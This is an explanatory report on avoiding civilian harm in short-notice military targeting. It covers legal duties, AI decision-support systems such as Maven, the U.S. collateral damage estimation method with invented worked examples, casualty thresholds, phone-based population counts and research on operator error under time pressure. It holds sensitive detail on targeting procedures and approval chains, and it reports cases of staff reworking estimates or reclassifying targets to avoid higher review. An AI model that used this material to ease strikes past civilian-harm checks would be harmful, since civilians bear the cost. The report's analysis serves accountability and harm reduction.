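# Avoiding civilian harm when people and machines choose military targets under time pressure

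## How short-notice strikes are decided, and where machines enter

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, decide how to attack it and check the result. In dynamic targeting, the short-notice form, staff find or confirm a target too late for the planned strike cycle. They often have minutes to decide whether they may lawfully attack it and to estimate how many civilians an attack would harm. They increasingly use decision-support systems, software that finds, ranks or assesses possible targets or strike options for a person to decide on. The people and the software form a human-machine team. When the team judges badly, civilians can die or lose their homes. Civilians can also die when the team judges correctly, because a commander may approve an attack knowing that it could kill them.

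### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, issued in November 2021, describes both forms of the process. In deliberate targeting, planners select, study and approve targets in advance, usually three or four days before the attack. This work produces the air tasking order, a daily document that matches aircraft and weapons to targets. About five of these orders are in progress at any time. Crews fly one while staff assess the previous one and prepare the next three.

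Dynamic targeting covers every target outside the day's order. The U.S. Air Force's older *Annex 3-60 Targeting* distinguishes it from deliberate targeting by the time available, not by whether the target is a building or a vehicle. Planners may watch a building for days, keep aircraft on call and strike when a particular person walks in, and the strike still counts as deliberate if they had time to put the mission in the order.

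Officially, the two forms of targeting differ only in the timing of their steps, but according to the same doctrine, haste also removes some of the analysis. Staff may give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack, and may divert an aircraft whose bombs suit a different target. The doctrine lists collateral damage, meaning civilian harm incidental to an attack on a military target, among the resulting risks. Commanders have to weigh those risks against the risk of losing the target.

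### One strike, step by step

Air Force doctrine breaks a dynamic strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call the sequence the kill chain. An invented case shows who does what. A drone films a truck with long tubes on its bed driving into a village. Rockets came from the same district the night before.

In the find step, an intelligence analyst notices the truck and nominates it as a possible target, because commanders have asked analysts to look for rocket launchers. In the fix step, staff point more sensors at the truck to identify it and locate it precisely. The combat operations division, the team in the air operations centre that runs the current day's missions, does most of this work. If that requires diverting a surveillance aircraft, the air component commander, who commands the air forces in the campaign, may have to decide. Staff also estimate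 how long the truck will remain open to attack, which determines how much time they have for the remaining steps.

Tracking means keeping sensors on the truck without a break. If it disappears behind a row of houses and a truck comes out the other side, staff may have to repeat the identification.

The target step can be the longest. Combat operations staff check the truck against the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire) and the no-strike list of protected sites. They choose a weapon and estimate the civilian harm the strike would cause (the collateral damage estimate). Intelligence officers advise on what the truck is, and military lawyers advise on the rules of engagement. The strike then needs approval. The joint force commander, who runs the whole campaign, can delegate that authority to the air component commander, who can pass it down to the director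 of the operations centre or the chief of combat operations. Some sensitive targets need approval from above the joint force commander. A strike can also need higher approval because of its expected civilian deaths, if commanders have set a limit on that number (a casualty threshold).

In the engage step, staff confirm once more that the truck is hostile and send the order to the pilot or drone crew, who fire. The crew may also need clearance from a controller on the ground or in a radar aircraft. In the assess step, staff turn sensors back to the scene to judge whether to strike again. The doctrine's description of this step covers the effect on the target but not a count of dead civilians.

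Real strikes are less orderly, with staff running steps in parallel to save time. If the drone that finds the truck is armed, finding and fixing can happen almost at once, and firing can follow without a lengthy approval process. A crew and one commander may then have to make the checks that several people made in the account above.

### The legal duties

The most detailed treaty rules on such attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Its basic rule, distinction, allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they are taking a direct part in the fighting.

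The proportionality rule in Articles 51 and 57 forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test depends on what the attacker expected, not on the outcome. It gives no formula for weighing a rocket launcher against civilian lives. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, written by former service members, accepts that how people strike this balance "inevitably reflects their perspective".

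Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to warn civilians where circumstances permit. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, attackers must pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. Queguiner, in an article on these precautions, argues that they are clear standards of conduct despite their flexible wording, and that the wording is flexible because mistakes and misjudgements are inevitable.

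Even after a strike is approved, an attacker must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Diakonia's *IHL Principle of Precautions in Attack* explains that forces can't rely only on earlier estimates and must take account of changes on the ground.

When attackers are unsure whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires them to treat that person as one. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. The treaty gives no percentage at which doubt begins, which matters when software assigns percentages to targets.

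The encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 ratifications of the treaty as of June 2025, but the United States and Iran signed it and never ratified it. Even so, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty. U.S. doctrine also applies the law of war to dynamic targeting.

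The care that the law demands before a strike depends largely on what is feasible. A check that takes an hour is not feasible when the targeted truck will leave in four minutes. If software can do the check in ten seconds, the check becomes feasible, and a commander who skips it has a weaker excuse. So faster tools can raise the legal standard of care as well as make it easier to meet.

### What decision-support systems do

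Some of these systems are very simple. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Traditional systems follow fixed rules, so the same input always produces the same output. Newer ones learn from examples. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study by Arthur Holland Michel with observations by the ICRC, opens by describing how such a system identifies a missile by how closely it matches the objects labelled "missile" in its training data. Learning lets software handle messy material such as drone video, but it also makes errors harder to predict, especially when an enemy is trying to cause them.

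*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides the outputs of AI decision support systems into descriptions, predictions and recommendations. The ICRC's examples range from a system that labels a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle to one that gives 85% confidence that the vehicle is a threatening enemy tank and recommends a strike with long-range artillery.

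Maven Smart System, the U.S. military's main platform of this kind, does nearly all of this work. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The data company Palantir is the system's main software contractor. A Pentagon official counted over 100,000 users in September 2026, about twice as many as in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

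CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, describes how the software handles a target. Vision models scan live satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target, which human analysts are supposed to review. The platform combines these detections with other intelligence on a single map, which Aalok Mehta of CSIS calls "essentially an overlay" (Al-Monitor, 2026). U.S. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. When a user selects a boxed object, an algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and ranks them by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches the effect in the same interface. Language models answer typed questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts draw up courses of action.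 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the same work used to take eight or nine separate systems, and people had to move detections from one to the next.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement. The evidence for the speed is decent. On judgement, CSIS notes that users can validate the machine's labels, but this doesn't show how often they catch mistakes. Much of the rest of its account draws on Palantir's documents and Pentagon demonstrations. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the usual term, "decision support systems", but don't assume that the systems support the people using them, since in many cases they appear to diminish the human role.

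Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun describe the danger from a decision-support system as indirect, because a wrong output harms someone only if a person believes it and acts on it. The distinction can be unclear because some systems, such as the Patriot air-defence system, have both a manual mode and a mode in which they fire on their own.

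### Three routes to civilian harm

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021), from the American research organisation CNA, draws on several thousand incidents and sorts the ways civilians come to harm into two types of misidentification and three of collateral damage. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a legal study of the U.S. counterterrorism campaign, has separate headings for civilians the attackers failed to detect and civilians who entered the target area after a weapon was released. Three of the ways civilians come to harm are enough to show where software can reduce or increase the risk.

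Misidentification means attacking a civilian person or object in the belief that it is a military target, as would happen if the tubes on the truck were irrigation pipes. Careful work later in the chain can't justify such a strike, because there is no military advantage to weigh against civilian deaths in the proportionality judgement. Software affects misidentification mainly at the find and fix steps, where it detects and labels objects, and again during tracking, where it may follow the wrong truck out from behind the houses. Combining several sensors can expose a wrong label. A false positive, here a civilian or non-hostile object judged to be hostile, can also start the targeting process for a truck that no analyst would have picked out. The ICRC is concerned about people whose behaviour matches a pattern associated with military targets, such as police officers who carry weapons legitimately.

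In other cases, the commander foresees the harm and accepts it. The truck is a launcher, a family lives next door, and the commander judges that their expected deaths would not be excessive. This may be lawful, and it can happen without anyone making a mistake. Software affects this kind of harm at the target step, through the collateral damage estimate and the choice of weapon. A system could propose a smaller warhead, or a later strike when the truck is on an empty road, but whether it does depends on the criteria its designers set for ranking options. The criteria CSIS lists for Maven's comparison of weapons do not include expected civilian harm, though CSIS says the interface includes information about civilian populations. A person must still decide what counts as excessive, since the ICRC holds that no technical indicator can replace that legal judgement.

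In the remaining cases, strikes harm civilians who were not seen or who arrived late, such as a family asleep, hidden from the camera by a roof, or a child who cycles into the lane after the crew has fired. Software can help during the fix and target steps by mapping what stands nearby. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that requires operators to check chosen data sources for schools, hospitals and housing around a target. During tracking and engagement, a detector could flag new arrivals in time for the crew to cancel, though there is very little time to act after release. The danger is that people will take an empty screen to mean that the building is empty.

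Some cases fit none of these cleanly. *Mistakes in War* has a heading for secondary explosions, where a strike sets off other explosive material. In these cases, staff may have seen every civilian nearby but badly underestimated the blast.

### More time for care, or more decisions

People who study these systems disagree about the effects of speed. Optimists argue that if software takes over collecting data, analysts can spend that time thinking. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that his analysts had spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. CNA goes further, arguing that militaries should use AI to reduce the harm war already does to civilians, rather than merely stop AI from adding to it.

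The opposing view is that commanders will use the saved time to carry out more strikes. The ICRC cites estimates that searches and analyses could take minutes instead of hours, or seconds instead of minutes. It contrasts this with "tactical patience", the practice of deliberately slowing down, which military guidance already recognises as a way to reduce civilian casualties. It also warns that when one system merges steps that people used to do separately, the person at the end can only accept or reject a finished plan, and may come to approve plans without scrutiny. Citing the reported Israeli use of such systems, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that they can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

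Both views can be right about the same software, because the outcome depends on task load, the number of cases a commander gives one person to judge in a fixed time. As an invented example, suppose an analyst has four cases in an eight-hour shift, or 120 minutes for each. On Cukor's proportions, the analyst spends about 3.6 of those minutes on judgement. If software cuts the collecting to six minutes a case, the analyst has 114 minutes to think about each. With the same software and fifty cases, the analyst is back to 3.6 minutes, and with eighty there is no time left to think.

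Even when people have time to check a machine's output, they may accept it without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Training can presumably help, but the U.S. Army is struggling to provide it fast enough. Mike Clowser, who leads the Army's training plan for Maven, said in 2026 that the system was reaching units so fast that instruction had to follow as quickly as possible.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Even without software, an analyst who expects rockets may watch two men lift a pipe and conclude that they are loading a launcher. Confirmation bias and over-reliance on machines can reinforce each other, since the ICRC notes that people over-rely on a machine's output especially when it fits their expectations. If software labels a truck as a launcher and the analyst was already looking for one, the analyst's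 agreement is weak evidence that the label is right, much weaker than agreement from a colleague who watched the same video without the label.

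## The collateral damage estimate and how well it predicts

The fullest published account of how U.S. forces estimate collateral damage at the target step is *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers. The trade publication Defense Daily reports that commands now use a newer, classified edition, so some details may have changed.

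The estimate is a forecast that holds only if staff have identified the target correctly, the weapon works as designed and the records of where nearby people are located are accurate. So its accuracy depends on how often those conditions are met as well as on the arithmetic.

### Five levels

At each of the method's five levels, analysts draw a hazard area around the target and check it for homes, schools and other civilian objects. If they find none, they call the estimate "low" and stop. Otherwise they call it "high" and go to the next level, which usually assumes a more restricted attack with a smaller hazard area.

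Level 1 involves the most checking. Analysts confirm that someone has positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. They check whether civilians also use it and whether hitting it could release toxic chemicals or cause a flood. Then they draw an area around it wide enough to contain the effects of almost any conventional weapon in the U.S. inventory. Level 2 narrows the choice to guided weapons, and Level 3 to a particular warhead and fuze. Through Level 3, the edge of the area is where a person standing unprotected in the open would have less than a 10% chance of a serious wound.

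Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors and, for most weapons, that the bomb explodes underground or inside the target. The main danger is then a collapsing building, so analysts assess how well neighbouring walls would withstand the blast. The Joint Chiefs of Staff admit that nobody had worked out the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although it had proved a significant hazard in operations.

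Analysts count people only at Level 5. They multiply the floor area of each affected building by a population density and a casualty factor, which is either 1 or 0.25 depending mainly on how close the building is. They then add up the results and round up to a whole person. The densities come from a regional table that lists types of building, such as village houses, schools, hospitals and warehouses, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. If the target has both military and civilian uses, analysts go to Level 5 automatically and count everyone inside as a civilian unless intelligence shows otherwise.

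The method leaves analysts some room for judgement. They may base the hazard area on the nearest building or on the weakest one, and the second choice can give a higher casualty figure. The Joint Chiefs allow both if analysts tell the commander what they assumed, but warn against presenting the result as a precise "casualty count".

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A strike would affect 2,000 square metres of floor space in a row of workshops. By day the workshops hold 0.005 people per square metre, or one person for every 200 square metres, and the strike would hurt half of the people in the affected area:

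0.005 × 2,000 × 0.5 = 5 people

The official method has no factor of 0.5, but an analyst would get that average if a third of the floor space were in buildings with a factor of 1 and the rest in buildings with a factor of 0.25.

Now change the time of day, or the use that the database records for the buildings:

| Recorded use | People per m², day | Day estimate | People per m², night | Night estimate |
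|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops | 0.005 | 5 | 0.0005 | 1 (0.5, rounded up) |
| Flats | 0.01 | 10 | 0.03 | 30 |

The bomb and the buildings are the same in every case, but at night the estimate varies from one expected casualty to thirty depending on how the database labels the buildings. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a population density that is wrong by a factor of ten makes the estimate wrong by a factor of ten, however well engineers understand the blast.

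Suppose the commander can approve strikes with up to three expected casualties. Expected casualties in the workshops are above that limit by day and below it at night, so the analyst would mark the estimate as low and add the restriction "Night attack only". This is sensible if the buildings are workshops, but if displaced families have moved in since someone recorded how the buildings were used, the restriction means the strike will happen when most of them are at home.

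Analysts can catch such changes with recent imagery. Under the 2015 instruction, they must warn the commander if they have no imagery less than 90 days old. An earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), allowed images up to 180 days old if nothing suggested that the area had changed, although a district can fill with refugees in much less time.

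### What staff skip when time is short

Certified analysts in an operations centre normally make the full estimate. For dynamic targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow a "field" estimate. A controller or observer on the ground, or the aircrew, usually makes it and typically gives it aloud. The Joint Chiefs call field estimation a degraded mode that can increase risk, and they want at least one certified analyst in the approval chain.

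Field estimates typically leave out Level 4. On its own this should make them more cautious, since Level 4 is where analysts shrink the hazard area. The lack of time to observe the target area is a more serious problem. A trained imagery analyst assesses a building's habitability only if time permits, and four minutes is too short to learn a neighbourhood's daily routine. If the target is moving, staff must also guess how close it will be to the nearest house when the weapon lands, which depends on the target's speed, the weapon's flight time and the delay between clearance and launch.

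Some attacks need no formal estimate. The Joint Chiefs exempt tank guns and many guns and rockets fired from aircraft because, they say, the risk comes from where the rounds scatter rather than from the explosion. The method also doesn't limit self-defence, including when troops are already in a firefight. The legal duties still apply in all these cases.

According to *Mistakes in War*, U.S. forces in Iraq and Syria often scanned an area for a few seconds before concluding that it held no civilians. A short scan of a street can't show who is indoors, and the coalition and its partners had advised residents to shelter at home. In November 2016, after two fighters tried to enter a house, a strike on it killed eight members of a family hiding inside, including a week-old baby.

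### Casualty thresholds

Commanders compare the Level 5 estimate with the casualty threshold. If the estimate is at or below the threshold for at least one time of day, it counts as low, and the strike can go ahead at that time unless something else requires higher approval. If the estimate is above the threshold at all times, the strike needs approval from the defense secretary or the president, unless they have delegated that authority. In the U.S. system, the threshold therefore determines who can approve the strike, not whether it is lawful.

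The number of expected civilian casualties at which a strike needs senior approval has varied a great deal. According to Gregory McNeal, a law professor who studied U.S. practice, the president or the defense secretary had to approve any pre-planned strike by the NATO-led force in Afghanistan if planners expected even one civilian casualty.

Israel's limits on civilian harm appear to have changed sharply between wars. According to the NZ Herald, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military said that in 2014 it accepted one civilian casualty for a high-level militant. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reported in December 2024 that, immediately after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the military let mid-ranking officers order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Officers could now attack rank-and-file militants at home among relatives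 and neighbours, instead of waiting until they were alone outside, according to the news site Nukta's summary of the investigation. The Israeli human rights group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, gave a figure of about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said that its forces had consistently acted lawfully, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*.

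These permissions seem to have mattered in practice. In *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, the London monitoring group Airwars quotes the newspaper citing Airwars' own data, which included 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. We can't tell from this count how many of those deaths officers had forecast.

Critics object that a threshold turns a legal judgement into a number. A threshold covers only expected civilian harm, while proportionality weighs that harm against military advantage, and experts disagree about when harm becomes excessive. With a threshold of five, a commander could approve a strike on one sentry that would probably kill four civilians, but would need a superior's approval for a strike that would probably kill six, even if the target were a rocket crew about to fire on a town. The first strike may well be the unlawful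 one. Busy staff may also treat any estimate below the threshold as permission to strike.

Staff can also change how they classify a target to get the approval they want. *Mistakes in War* describes a case from March 2017 in which planners were about to strike a house where they believed Islamic State fighters slept when someone spotted three children on the roof. The targeting team added the children to the casualty worksheet the next day. It also reclassified the house as a weapons factory, a more valuable target that could justify the strike without review by a higher authority.

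Defense Daily reported that the U.S. military removed the threshold from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018, thinks that militaries need a threshold or something like it. Without one, she argues, commanders don't have to discuss before a campaign how much civilian harm is acceptable. That is a good reason to use a threshold to trigger scrutiny, but not to treat it as a permitted level of civilian harm.

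### Counting people by their phones

A limit of 20 civilians protects people only if staff can tell a building with 20 people in it from one with 60. The New York Times found that the Israeli military assessed the risk to civilians with a "crude statistical model", in the words of Nukta's summary. According to the NZ Herald, software estimated the number of civilians in an area by combining image recognition on drone footage with a count of smartphones connecting to mobile-phone towers. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) describes a related tool that tracked phones to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza, which the military had ordered the entire population to leave. The organisation based its account on official statements, Israeli military material, media reports and interviews, and calls this information incomplete.

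Phone data covers a whole district at once and updates quickly, but converting a count of phones into a count of people requires an assumption about how many people there are per active phone. Errors mostly push the estimate down, because young children don't carry phones and people still in the building aren't counted if their phones have a flat battery or no network. Flat batteries and network outages both become more common under bombardment.

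Location is a separate problem, because a connection to a tower only places a phone somewhere in the area that the tower serves. In a hypothetical district, 100 buildings held 1,000 people before a war. Phone activity has fallen by three-quarters, so staff infer that 250 people remain, or 2.5 per building. Even if that total is right, 50 of those people may be sheltering together in one cellar. Staff would then forecast three people in that building when it actually held 50. If half of the remaining residents also have dead phones, the district holds 500 people and the cellar may hold even more than 50.

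Watching one building for days would catch much of this, but it takes the surveillance aircraft and time that the phone count saves.

### Forecasts against outcomes

The figures most favourable to the U.S. method come from McNeal, who reported that fewer than 1% of pre-planned operations that followed it caused collateral damage. When harm did occur, the cause was a failure to identify the target in 70% of cases, a weapon malfunction in 22%, and a deliberate decision to accept the harm in 8%. By these figures, the method worked well when its conditions held. But they exclude short-notice strikes, and the accuracy of the 1% figure depends on how well the military detects the harm it causes.

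Records from the air war against Islamic State give strong reasons to doubt that the military can reliably measure the civilian harm its strikes cause. Azmat Khan, a journalist and co-author of *Mistakes in War*, sued the Pentagon and obtained more than 1,300 of its assessments of reported civilian harm in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military had accepted just over 200 of the reports as credible, and across all the assessments, officials had visited a strike site to gather evidence only once. Reporters for The New York Times visited the sites of 60 accepted cases and about three dozen others. Where they could find the exact place and interview survivors, they also examined wreckage and checked death certificates and hospital records. The military had acknowledged in its documents that children were killed or injured in 27% of accepted cases, but the figure was 62% in the sample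 that reporters investigated on the ground.

The newspaper also compared the causes of harm:

| Cause | Does the estimate cover it? | In the military's records | At the sites visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | No | 4% of accepted cases | 17% of cases, nearly a third of deaths and injuries |
| Civilians present but undetected | Yes, if the records of building use and density are right | A fifth of cases | 37% of cases, nearly three-quarters of deaths and injuries |
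| Secondary explosions | No | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of deaths and injuries |
| Civilians who arrived after release | No, unless staff could predict their presence | Over half of accepted cases, but 10% of casualties | No figure |

The shares overlap because one strike can go wrong in several ways. In March 2017, an attack on two snipers on a roof in Mosul set off explosives inside the building and killed at least 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors. Staff did not know about the explosives or the civilians.

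The military was best at finding harm that its cameras could record, such as when a man walked into view before the bomb landed. There were many such cases, but relatively few people died in them. Far more of the harm at the visited sites was to families nobody had detected. The estimate failed there at a task it was designed to do, since Level 5 is meant to count people in buildings.

Before a night raid on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015, staff forecast no civilian deaths and listed a shed as the nearest civilian object. A military investigation found that as many as 70 civilians had died. The planners didn't know that displaced people who couldn't afford rent were living around the industrial district. The estimation method also leaves out secondary explosions because nobody can predict them consistently, even though one should be expected at a factory full of explosives.

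Pressure to produce a low estimate made things worse. The air force's chief of targets told investigators that his staff had spent hours "working and reworking this target" to make the estimate "executable", and that this was standard practice in the campaign. The method is meant to help planners choose smaller weapons that spare the neighbours, but at Hawija, reducing the calculated blast radius did not reduce the danger from the explosives already in the building.

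Before a strike in west Mosul in March 2016, planners saw ten children playing near a suspected chemical weapons site. They wrongly classed the children as passers-by and concluded that bombing at night would reduce the danger to them. One participant objected that the children probably lived in or near the compound, given local customs about where children may play. The strike went ahead, and The New York Times later found that it had killed 21 members of a civilian family.

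These cases don't give an error rate for the method. Each began with a report of civilian harm, so the collection leaves out strikes where staff expected deaths and nobody died, as well as strikes where people died but nobody reported it.

The forecast misses more harm from misidentification than the 4% in the military's records suggests. CNA (2018) attributes about half of all civilian casualties that U.S. forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one of its examples, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also state in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. The shares differ partly because the wars and counting methods differ. In all of these cases, an analyst could have done the estimate perfectly and still have counted only the civilians nearby, because the people at the aimpoint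 were assumed to be the enemy.

A fair test would compare the estimates with counts on the ground for a random sample of strikes, including those that drew no complaints. Analysts cited by Defense Daily say the U.S. military has never calibrated its estimates against real-world data, despite calls to do so in 2010 and 2018. The Pentagon says it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes, Defense Daily reported. Both statements could be true, since engineers can refine a blast radius without anyone checking how many people were in the buildings hit. Calibration might also show that staff overestimate the harm in some kinds of strike, which would let commanders attack targets they now leave alone.

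## Models of an operator who runs out of time

A collateral damage estimate assumes that someone has identified the target correctly. In dynamic targeting, that person may have had only seconds to look at it, with other possible targets still to check. Psychologists have studied hurried decisions by interviewing experts and timing people in laboratories. Engineers have since written equations for how often a person makes mistakes as the number of cases grows.

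### Recognition-primed decisions

The psychologist Gary Klein doubted that anyone at a fire has time to decide the way standard theories assume people do, by listing their options, scoring each one and choosing the best. For a U.S. Army study, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years of experience, about their hardest recent incidents. They examined 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently.

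The officers rarely felt that they had made a decision. In over 80% of cases they recognised the situation as a familiar type and responded in the usual way for that type, a process Klein and colleagues named recognition-primed decision-making. They compared two or more options in fewer than 12% of cases. Nearly four in five decisions took less than a minute.

Recognition can also alert an expert that something is wrong. One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water did little, and the house grew very hot and oddly quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but the researchers thought he had noticed that the combination of heat, quiet and the water's small effect didn't match an ordinary house fire.

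The study is good evidence of how experts decide quickly, but not of how often they are right. Klein and colleagues studied the decision process, and they found errors of judgement in some incidents. They relied on the officers' memories and sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves. Recognition also depends on experience. Local crews had never seen anything like the fire at an oil pumping station, and officers there made many decisions in group discussions. Some of those decisions took hours.

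Targeting staff also get worse feedback than firefighters. A fire officer can often see within a minute whether the water is working. The U.S. military rarely visited the places it had bombed in Iraq and Syria, so an analyst who mistook a farmer's truck for a rocket launcher might never find out, and might make the same mistake just as quickly the next time.

Naval officers also rely on recognition. The U.S. Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes an analysis of how a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer work together in air defence. When the two assessed a situation, 87% of their exchanges of information involved matching what they saw to something they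 had met before, and 12% involved working out a new explanation. They chose 94% of their actions by recognising which tactic applied under the rules of engagement.

In crowded simulations, experienced officers confused track 7003 with track 7033 (a track is one object followed on radar) and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some stuck to their first assessment of a threat whatever new information arrived.

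To help officers, the Navy built a prototype display that kept each track's history on screen and listed the evidence for and against the current threat assessment. Eight expert teams each ran two scenarios with the prototype and two without it. With the prototype, they identified more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, though not late, and more often defended themselves in time against imminent threats. But the reported measures did not include attacks on harmless aircraft. The officers rated the list of evidence highly as a way to avoid such attacks, which is encouraging but only their opinion.

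Some of the time pressure came from the rules of engagement rather than the number of tracks. In the Persian Gulf scenarios described in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999), crews had to check that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before they warned it. The waters were so narrow that a hostile aircraft could often fire before leaving that airspace. Inexperienced students often mishandled these cases.

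### Speed against accuracy

*The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces laboratory research on how haste affects accuracy to a 1911 experiment in which people judged which of two lines was longer, and their accuracy varied with the time they took. Most current theories explain the trade-off by supposing that a person takes in noisy evidence bit by bit and answers when the balance in favour of one option reaches a threshold. A lower threshold leads to a faster answer but gives the noise less chance to average out, so the answer is more likely to be the result of noise.

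For example, an analyst with an hour might watch a truck through three passes of a drone before calling it a launcher, but one with only a minute has to decide after a single pass, in which a shadow may have looked like a launch rail. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* supports this account with an experiment in which people under time pressure took in information faster but settled for less of it before choosing.

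Haste can also push errors in one direction. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They had no reliable bias with time targets of eight or six seconds, but at four and two seconds they leaned towards answering that the faces matched. An analyst with the same bias, comparing a man on video with a photograph of a wanted militant, would mistake more strangers for the militant when hurried. The participants were not choosing military targets, so analysts may not show the same bias.

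In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people under high time pressure searched less of an X-ray image before deciding it was clear, and were less accurate. But they did not rely more on an automated aid, so time pressure doesn't always make people defer to a machine.

When people can set their own pace, they may handle extra cases by taking longer instead of becoming less accurate, but staff tracking a truck that is about to leave can't take longer. Participants in *The Influence of Set Size in a Dynamic Decision-Making Task* steered a simulated ship among three, six or nine others and tried to spot the hostile one from its movements. Their accuracy above chance did not differ with the number of ships, but they took more steps when there were more ships.

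These experiments don't provide error rates for people selecting military targets. Palada, Neal and colleagues point out in *Evidence accumulation in a complex task* that the usual mathematical models of the trade-off describe people making choices about simple stimuli in around one second. Identifying a truck can take minutes and require several kinds of evidence.

### The radar-screen task

In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) measure how often people err at each task load, then calculate which cases a machine should pass to them. This avoids having to model the operator's thinking. Canada's Department of National Defence helped fund the work.

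The participants watched a simulated radar screen, closely modelled on an earlier naval air-defence simulation. Each moving dot was either hostile or non-hostile. Clicking on a dot brought up details such as its speed, altitude, origin and electronic emissions. Participants checked these against a decision tree the researchers had given them, then pressed one of two buttons.

An operator who correctly follows the tree labels 87% of hostile objects as hostile (the true positive rate), but also 4.6% of harmless objects (the false positive rate). Even this operator makes some errors, because some harmless objects have the same readings as hostile ones.

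The machine examines the whole batch before the operator does. For each object it calculates *p*, the probability that the object is hostile. It then either labels the object itself or refers it to the operator, who makes a fresh and final decision. The number of objects referred in a two-minute round, *w*, is the operator's task load. The operator's true-positive and false-positive rates both depend on *w*, so Kaza and colleagues write them as functions, P_tp(*w*) and P_fp(*w*), which are the only information the machine needs about the operator.

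### Ten objects in two minutes

Kaza and colleagues found that a very simple model came fairly close to their participants' results. In the model, the operator takes 12 seconds to check each object and so can check ten in a two-minute round. The operator properly checks every object if there are ten or fewer. If there are more, the operator checks ten picked at random, and software labels the rest hostile or non-hostile with equal probability, as it did in the experiment with objects that participants had not reached.

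With fifteen objects, the model gives these rates:

True positive rate = (10 × 0.87 + 5 × 0.5) / 15 ≈ 75%

False positive rate = (10 × 0.046 + 5 × 0.5) / 15 ≈ 20%

These figures, like the others in this part and the next, are calculated from the model, not measured. The machine follows a simpler decision tree, which catches 81% of hostile objects and flags 18% of harmless ones. So the operator is clearly better than the machine at ten objects and slightly worse at fifteen, even though the quality of each check is the same.

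The change looks worse to someone acting on the labels. If four in five objects are harmless, as Kaza and colleagues assumed in their computer simulations, about 17% of the objects labelled hostile would be harmless when a round has ten objects, and about 51% when it has fifteen.

Most of those extra false positives come from the random labels. Kaza and colleagues note that they chose random labelling for convenience and that other applications could use another rule. The table shows what the simple model gives for fifteen objects under four different rules:

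| Rule for the five objects the operator doesn't reach | Hostile objects caught | Harmless objects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Label at random | 75% | 20% |
| Label all non-hostile | 58% | 3% |
| Label all hostile | 91% | 36% |
| Use the machine's label | 85% | 9% |

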